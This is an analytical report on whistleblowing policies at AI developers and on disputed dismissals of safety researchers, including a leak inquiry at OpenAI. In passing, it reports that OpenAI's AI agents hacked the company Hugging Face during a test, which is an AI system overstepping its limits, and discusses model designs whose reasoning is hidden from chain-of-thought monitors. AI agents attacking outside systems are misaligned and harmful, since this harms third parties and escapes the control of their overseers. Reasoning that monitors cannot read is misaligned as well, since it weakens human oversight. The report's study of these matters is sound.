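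| | Criticism while employed | Criticism after leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing contracts | Still forbidden | Forbidden in the text, though an executive has promised not to enforce it |
| New hires' contracts | Still forbidden | No longer forbidden |

Employees have asked Google to amend the existing contracts, with good reason. An executive's statement to staff is easier to reverse than a contract, and a former employee may not have a copy of the statement years later.

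The ban on criticism during employment is more relevant to dismissal. A researcher who publicly calls a product launch unsafe has arguably broken a term of her contract, and Google could cite that as misconduct. This ground is much more specific than a breach of trust, so she knows in advance what she may not do and can't complain that the rule is vague. But she also has no freedom to disagree in public unless the law protects what she says.

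Outside assessors had not noticed the clause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assesses whether their non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. AIWI reports that Google scored seven out of ten on this measure in the edition of the grades current in January 2026. OpenAI also scored seven, Meta and xAI scored zero, and Anthropic scored ten for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than harsh contracts.

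### Promises not to retaliate

Most leading developers also keep their internal reporting policies private. By January 2026, OpenAI had published its full policy and Anthropic had published part of its policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full policy. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. AIWI has run a campaign asking companies to publish their policies, and The Information reported that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

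OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff report AI safety issues, but only as violations of a law, a regulation or a company policy. The new version adds a category of "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include new and risky model capabilities and inadequate safeguards against misuse. A researcher whose tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon could therefore report this as a safety concern, even though no law forbids the model's release. On paper, the policy protects more reports than a statute that covers only illegal conduct.

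OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Good faith means a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. The policy also covers ordinary disagreement. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in normal research and launch discussions, and it promises to protect good-faith debate.

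OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. It needs some such exclusion, because otherwise anyone who had raised a concern could call a bad review retaliation. But a manager who is tired of a researcher's objections can describe her in a review as difficult to work with, and the policy doesn't explain how an investigator would decide whether that was honest feedback.

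The policy's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. OpenAI protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other authorities, and staff don't need to notify the company first. It makes no similar promise about journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. In an appendix on the European Union, the company notes that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. On the policy's introductory web page, OpenAI says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. A researcher who tells METR more than the company has authorised would therefore have to rely on the law for protection.

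Safety concerns also go through a less formal process at OpenAI than misconduct reports do. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, promises an update within thirty days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and OpenAI states that its review of them is not a formal investigation. In that review, the compliance team works with subject experts to consider whether the right people are making the decision at issue with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the decision was properly made.

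AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings, though the company said it was already working on a revision. By AIWI's preliminary count, the revision significantly or partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and little detail on how independent the compliance team is from executives. It also found no explicit commitment to some requirements of California's frontier AI law, such as monthly updates to the person who made a report. Employees can't tell from the policy whether OpenAI does these things in practice.

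Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it deals with suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Other policies, unpublished at the time, cover other violations. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the plan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promises to monitor whether it follows the whistleblowing policy and to have outsiders review this, which AIWI had not seen any other frontier developer commit to.

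The scope of this policy depends on a framework that Anthropic can rewrite and last revised in February 2026. If the company dropped one of its safety commitments, an employee who objected would no longer be reporting a breach, though she could still use another channel. On its transparency page, Anthropic lists the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services. It also says that confidentiality protections let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This assurance is broader, but much less detailed than the definitions in OpenAI's policy.

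Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of the code, another company policy or the law. A researcher who believes that a lawful and fully approved release is dangerous has no violation to report, so she would have to rely on the company's general encouragement to speak up. Kirsch's experience suggests that internal reports may achieve little. He says he challenged the non-disparagement clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. Google announced its changes only after he and Liguori went public.

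### How far the promises bind

A company may face no legal penalty for breaking one of these promises. AIWI warns that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Most American technology companies' contracts include an at-will disclaimer, which typically preserves management's full discretion. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy showing that the company's promise is enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

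In California, written policies can limit dismissals despite an at-will disclaimer, as Guz v. Bechtel showed. An OpenAI employee could argue that "strictly prohibits" is a definite commitment, whereas the company only "aims" to send an acknowledgement within two days. Her success would probably depend on the disclaimers in her contract. She would need this argument less if a statute already protected her report.

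Anthropic's policy describes internal reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. Employees would need to know because a statute would still protect them if Anthropic withdrew the policy, while a voluntary promise might not.

The published promises don't narrow the grounds for dismissal either. They forbid the company to dismiss someone for raising a concern, but it can still dismiss her for something else. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI argues against a release in March, and in April mistakenly tells METR something she isn't allowed to disclose. OpenAI could dismiss her for the disclosure without breaking its policy. If she believed the real reason was her argument in March, she could complain of retaliation, and OpenAI's own investigators would decide whether she was right.

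## Dismissals of safety staff and the reasons given

Several safety staff at AI developers have lost their jobs after criticising their employers, and in each well-known case the company gave a different reason. Useful points of comparison are what the person had said beforehand, what reason the employer gave, whether that reason was specific and in writing, who investigated, and what the two sides still dispute.

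### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied harms such as bias in AI systems. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or to take the names of Google staff off it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google refused them, she would agree a date to leave. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. It added that parts of an email she had sent to colleagues, which criticised the company's diversity efforts, were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

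Google gave its reason in writing and identified the email, but "expectations of a Google manager" is as open-ended a reason as a lack of integrity. The company later reviewed how it had handled her departure and changed some procedures, but did not publish the findings.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked her out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. Both accounts could be true, because someone can break a security rule while gathering evidence of mistreatment.

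### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and later shared it with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that the main official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. When asked what was still confidential in it, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it dismissed him rather than just warning him. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July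 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Because this reason was specific, outsiders could judge it, and many thought the line about 2027–2028 was hardly a secret. Mowshowitz later observed that stating the offence had made OpenAI look worse. A company that reaches the same conclusion will say less the next time it dismisses a critic, whether or not it has good grounds.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice president in charge of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the advocacy group Demand Progress in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), she had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. The Journal reported that OpenAI's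 stated reason for dismissing her was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

An employer that receives a discrimination complaint has to investigate it, even if the accused person has objected to its next product. It also has good reason to keep the details private to protect the person who complained. Outsiders therefore know about the accusation and the denial but can't assess the evidence.

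### Monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is better documented than the earlier cases, because all three have given their accounts in some detail and OpenAI has responded several times. The case starts with the technical question of how well people can supervise an AI model by reading its reasoning.

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they can check it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Monitorability is how well such checks work. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve monitorability. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One threat to monitorability is a design that lets a model do more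 of its reasoning internally, which might make the model more capable but would leave people less of its reasoning to read.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent after their dismissal, describes their work at the company. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised the term. Balesni tested whether models behaved as their developers intended.

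In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this change. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted, Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

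By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then removed company secrets from the proposal and sent that version to Greenblatt. This was delicate even with permission, because it is hard to negotiate a ban on certain designs without saying something about which designs are possible.

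Korbak was also working with outsiders on a separate matter. In July, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but the scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access.

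OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical contact. The inquiry lasted six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

So both Korbak and Balesni had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt, who was both taking part in the investigation and campaigning against the kind of design OpenAI wanted to keep secret. In the letter, none of the three claims to have reported lawbreaking or gone to a regulator. They made their criticisms through internal argument, public posts, a petition and work with outsiders that they say was part of their jobs.

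### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but said he worried about starting a race to build models nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its global security investigations team called in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. Security officers examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically.

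About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The first press reports appeared on 1 October.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three say they weren't the source either and don't know who was. They add that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs. Pachocki's worry about a race partly supports this argument, since publicity about a powerful new technique could tempt rivals to copy it. But an employee alarmed by the technique might also have leaked it to warn people.

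OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of talking to The Information. The inquiry apparently began with one suspected offence and ended in dismissals for different ones. Investigators who look for one thing often find another, so this isn't sinister in itself. But a thorough search of almost any safety researcher's messages might turn up something that breaks a rule.

Because the messages had been deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could use them to show whether the researchers had revealed secrets. An employer could reasonably object to disappearing messages, particularly in conversations about its work. Korbak says they are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley, and they do prevent deleted messages from leaking if someone steals the phone.

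### What OpenAI told each researcher

OpenAI did not give all three researchers the same reason, though commentators usually discuss them together. No full record of the meetings is public, so this account relies heavily on what the researchers say the company told them.

Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust because I interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". This is slightly more specific than his post on X, which mentioned only how he had communicated with METR, but it doesn't identify any message. He and Balesni both say the company also mentioned their use of disappearing messages.

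OpenAI's policy on raising concerns counts the use of unapproved channels as misconduct, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal. Korbak's defence is mostly about how the rules worked in practice. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, says the company was developing its policies "in real time", and maintains that he made every effort to follow them as they then stood. Dismissing him for using Signal looks selective if managers knew that staff used it with outsiders and said nothing, but looks like ordinary enforcement if they had told him to stop or had disciplined others for the same thing. Neither side has published evidence on these points.

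Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, quotes his denial that he had ever shared any. In the letter, the three say that he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

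If Balesni reported the conversation accurately, OpenAI objected at least partly to how much he talked to outsiders. An employee can learn which facts she must not reveal, but can't easily tell how much conversation is too much, especially if her job includes persuading other organisations to sign an agreement. However, a manager may have put the point loosely in a tense call, and the company may have had particular disclosures in mind.

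Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to Signal or METR. The executive had given her access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal, but IT didn't. Her email program displayed both accounts in one inbox without showing which messages were for whom. In September she accidentally opened a sensitive email meant for the executive. She says she reported it within minutes and asked again for IT to remove her access. She denies sharing the email's contents.

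Much of this could be checked, because OpenAI's IT department should have a record of Wang's requests and its mail system may show how often she opened the executive's messages. A high number would not prove much, since someone reading a combined inbox will open other people's messages without meaning to. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it must object to something Wang did with it. OpenAI has not said publicly what that was.

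### OpenAI's public account

OpenAI's first statement, before it named anyone, said that three people had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled such information outside established procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

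The three sent their letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI and posted it on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the organisation, to keep its models monitorable, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on working with those groups, so that "no one has to guess" where the limits are.

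OpenAI disputed their account of the dismissals but agreed with nearly everything else. In a staff memo sent the day before they posted the letter, an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company publicly repeated that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. When the Journal later asked about Signal, the spokeswoman said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

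These statements are consistent with one another, which counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that invents a reason often changes it when questioned. But they are so general that later facts could hardly contradict them. OpenAI has said there was more misconduct without saying what it was, and Mowshowitz points out that the company hasn't claimed to have told the three about it either.

The researchers say a rumour was circulating about a shared "board-level memo". They call it a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them. If the memo was the undisclosed reason for the dismissals, OpenAI dismissed them without hearing their answer to the most serious charge. Otherwise, someone was spreading a damaging story about former colleagues that had no bearing on their dismissal. The public record doesn't show which is true, or whether OpenAI's leaders had anything to do with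 the rumour.

Confidentiality can explain why a company says little to the public, but not so easily why it says little to the people it dismissed, who had already seen whatever information they allegedly mishandled. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". However, lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing, since a dismissed employee can use a detailed letter in court. A company that had genuine reasons for the dismissals might therefore also decline to write.

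The timing of the dismissals doesn't help much to decide between the two accounts. OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates at the same hour, although the reasons it reportedly gave Wang had little in common with those it gave the other two. This suggests that something else linked them, and the researchers think it was their advocacy. But all three were also among the subjects of the leak inquiry, and OpenAI may have acted on all the results at once. OpenAI also didn't act as soon as they spoke out. Korbak had criticised the company publicly while working there, and it had still given him one of its most sensitive assignments.

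### Congress and later events

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the dismissals "outrageous" within days of the first reports and said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked him eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

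The lawmakers connected the dismissals to an earlier warning. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

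Individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by late November 2026, though it may have answered privately.

In the letter, the Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which does not fit well with the researchers' own defence that they revealed no secrets and talked to outsiders because it was their job. If that is true, they are better described as employees who dissented and then lost their jobs over authorised work. If they mishandled information, as OpenAI says, whether they were whistleblowers would depend on what they shared and why. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were acceptable.

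None of the three appears to have brought a legal claim over the dismissals so far. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, and accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, so the lawsuit might eventually bring out documents about how managers treated staff who raised concerns.

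In November OpenAI also signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The researchers had feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened.

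The three researchers are still dissatisfied with the terms for outside evaluators. In September Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes short pilot projects in which evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system and can talk only to certain staff. All three objected that this arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni added that in the week OpenAI dismissed him, he had seen evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" It is not publicly known whether anyone involved in the decision to dismiss him knew about that remark.

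### Comparing the cases

The table sets the seven people side by side. It records what each side says, not what anyone has proved.

| Person | Criticism beforehand | Ground the employer gave | Specific and in writing? | Who investigated | Main dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Objected to withdrawing a paper; criticised diversity efforts | Accepted a resignation; email fell short of what it expects of managers | In writing; the email was identifiable but the standard was vague | Google reviewed the matter afterwards | Whether she resigned |
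| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Criticised Google's treatment of Gebru | Moved confidential documents and private data out of the company | Fairly specific public statement | Google | Whether her criticism was the real reason |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Warned the board about weak security | Shared an internal document with outsiders | Specific, by his account | OpenAI | Whether the document was confidential; what part his memo played |
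| Product policy executive, OpenAI, 2026 | Opposed "adult mode" | Sex discrimination against a colleague | Clear type of offence; details not public | Not public | Whether she discriminated |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Wanted more access for METR; criticised OpenAI publicly | Used unsanctioned channels with a third party | Partly specific; nothing in writing, he says | OpenAI's security team | What he shared; whether norms allowed the channel |
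| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Campaigned against models that people can't monitor | Spoke too much to safety organisations, by his account | Vague; no written explanation, he says | OpenAI's security team | Whether he shared secrets; whether managers approved |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Called for slower AI development | Repeatedly accessed an executive's email, by her account | Fairly specific; no written explanation, she says | OpenAI's security team | Whether it was an accident; what OpenAI objected to |

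In five of the seven cases, the employer cited the handling of information. Critics of AI companies tend to see this as an excuse, and it would be a convenient one because nearly everyone who works on safety handles secrets and talks to outsiders. But that also gives safety staff more opportunities than most employees to actually break a confidentiality rule. One would expect this pattern whether companies were using the rules against critics or enforcing them honestly.

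None of these reports establishes motive. A company may discover a real offence by someone it already wanted to dismiss, and its managers may not know how much the person's criticism affected their decision. Evidence about other employees would help show whether OpenAI would also have dismissed a researcher who had disappearing messages on his phone but had never criticised anything. The leak inquiry covered people besides the three, so OpenAI may know the answer. US courts can use such comparisons to test an employer's stated reason, but no court has examined these dismissals.

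The cases also can't show how often critics lose their jobs. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dismissal if the person is well known or willing to talk than if they accept severance and promise to keep quiet, which would make the known cases an undercount. But a safety researcher dismissed for obvious misconduct has little reason to publicise it, so retaliation is probably plausible in a larger share of the known cases than of all dismissals.

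Even a complete list of dismissed critics would not show whether a company dismisses critics at a higher rate than other staff. Suppose a company employs 100 staff who criticise it and 900 who don't, and dismisses three of the critics in a year. If it also dismisses nine of the others, critics are three times as likely to lose their jobs, at 3% against 1%. If it dismisses 27 of the others, the rates are equal. Press reports would look much the same in both cases, because only the three critics would make the news.

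The critics who stayed are the least documented. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and the three dismissed employees can account for fewer than 1% of its 394 signatures. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than arguing alone with a vice president, so this figure is weak evidence about the risk Korbak took. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would be a closer comparison, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI promoted, sidelined or dismissed them.

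## What surveys and experiments show about retaliation and silence

Press reports can't show how often companies punish critics, and they show even less about people who never speak up. Researchers have tried to measure both, mostly in other industries. Each of their studies tests one part of the argument that a vague ground for dismissal discourages dissent. Some measure whether employees know what they can safely say, or how often employers retaliate. Others test whether people speak up more when retaliation would harm them less, and whether a contract term can silence people even if no court would enforce it.

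### What AI company staff know and expect

AIWI has run an anonymous survey of staff at AI companies. It sent people in its network a separate link for each company and invited responses publicly. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

Koch said that 55% of respondents either did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have or did not know where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted their own ability to judge how serious a risk was, and none was confident that a government agency would understand a report and act on it.

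These answers bear on p in the decision model, the added risk of dismissal that an employee thinks she takes by speaking. An employee who has never read her company's policy has to guess at that risk, though the policy's wording can't deter her. If most staff resemble the people AIWI surveyed, what they hear about colleagues who spoke up probably affects them more than anything in a policy.

The figures are rough because Koch gave percentages rather than counts, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing are probably more worried than their colleagues, which would exaggerate distrust. They are also more likely to have looked for help, so even fewer of their colleagues may know where to find it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has donated to AIWI, and OpenAI removed him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he took concerns to its board. The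 results predate OpenAI's longer policy and Anthropic's publication of part of its own policy.

Staff may fear subtle retaliation more than dismissal. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their policies, quotes a respondent who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. Narrower grounds for dismissal would do little to help someone who expects to lose a project or get a bad review.

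In 2026 AIWI opened a further survey, developed with Coventry University, to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. AIWI promises on the survey page not to collect metadata, but says in the page's FAQ that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that nervous employees might well notice. AIWI does not appear to have published results by late November 2026. It also says it will not compare companies, so the survey won't show whether staff are quieter where the grounds for dismissal are vaguer.

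Staff at AI companies do voice safety concerns among themselves. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen employees after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly quit Anthropic over safety. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon's message was what they had all been saying: "It's just public-facing now." Six interviewees said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July. All this happened before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, so it can't show how the dismissals affected anyone.

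People have been more careful when fewer colleagues joined them. Thirteen current and former employees signed the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn the public. By AIWI's count, the signers included four current OpenAI employees, all of whom withheld their names.

Fear is also only one possible reason for silence. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to address them. In the decision model, these engineers would have a low V, the value they place on speaking, because they expect it to achieve little, and protecting them from dismissal would not raise V.

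### How often employers retaliate

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of corporate whistleblowers. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than either auditors or the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The figure is based on the employees' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, who were presumably harder to punish.

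*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found a lower rate. Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, and typically spent one and a half to three hours researching each. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects. The ranges allow for cases in which the facts were unclear. Four people received death threats.

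Neither study estimates the risk to a researcher who objects to a release in a meeting. Both start from cases that became public, and retaliation makes a case more likely to become public. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns and their employers punish 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 become well known, along with 10 of the other 950, two thirds of the well-known cases involve retaliation, although only 5% of all the employees who raised concerns were punished. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people who succeeded in exposing something. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, so even a complete list of known frauds would miss most of the employees who saw one.

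The samples also differ on where people report first. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone outside the organisation. But AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three quarters of the recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally. The fame of Beri and Baker's cases probably explains some of the difference, since a concern that a manager fixes quickly rarely makes the news. The SEC figure is probably the better guide for AI developers, although it is also selective because it covers only people who eventually went to a regulator. If most people go to their managers first, they first risk retaliation before anyone outside knows about their concern.

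AIWI has also collected cases from AI and large technology companies. It reviewed more than 70 and published 22. Six of these involve named people, and the other 16 involve staff who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Three of the six named people later founded organisations, and one still works for the same company. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla, but received only about £10,000 and remains out of work. AIWI chose which cases to publish, so they can't show how common these outcomes are.

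AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but so could journalists' growing interest in AI companies. Anonymity may not protect people for long. One case concerns a report that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information.

### What happens when speaking up costs less

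In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, one in three said fear of negative consequences would stop them reporting misconduct. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result. A bigger problem is that only 22% said they had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, so most respondents were predicting how they would behave.

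*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, examined workers' actual behavior using changes in US states' unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly, so they should lead to more complaints if fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet. The study found that employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator when benefits rose.

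This is a direct test of L, what an employee loses if her employer dismisses her. It is more convincing than a survey because the workers had not chosen their state's benefits and did not know that anyone was studying them. It doesn't rule out every other explanation, since a state that raises benefits may also be changing in other ways. But it supports the basic claim that people weigh what they would lose with their job before they complain.

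Unemployment benefits are tiny compared with pay at AI developers. California's maximum has long been $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all. The hypothetical researcher dismissed without cause after 18 months loses $1.4 million, or $1.2 million on average if she has a 20% chance of recovering $1 million in court. If speaking adds 5 percentage points to her risk of dismissal, the full benefit lowers her expected cost from $60,000 to $59,415, a difference of $585 that she would hardly notice. The wording of her dismissal could still affect whether she receives the benefit, because US states generally deny it to people dismissed for misconduct.

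Large rewards might lead more employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes a fraud on the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The industries also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

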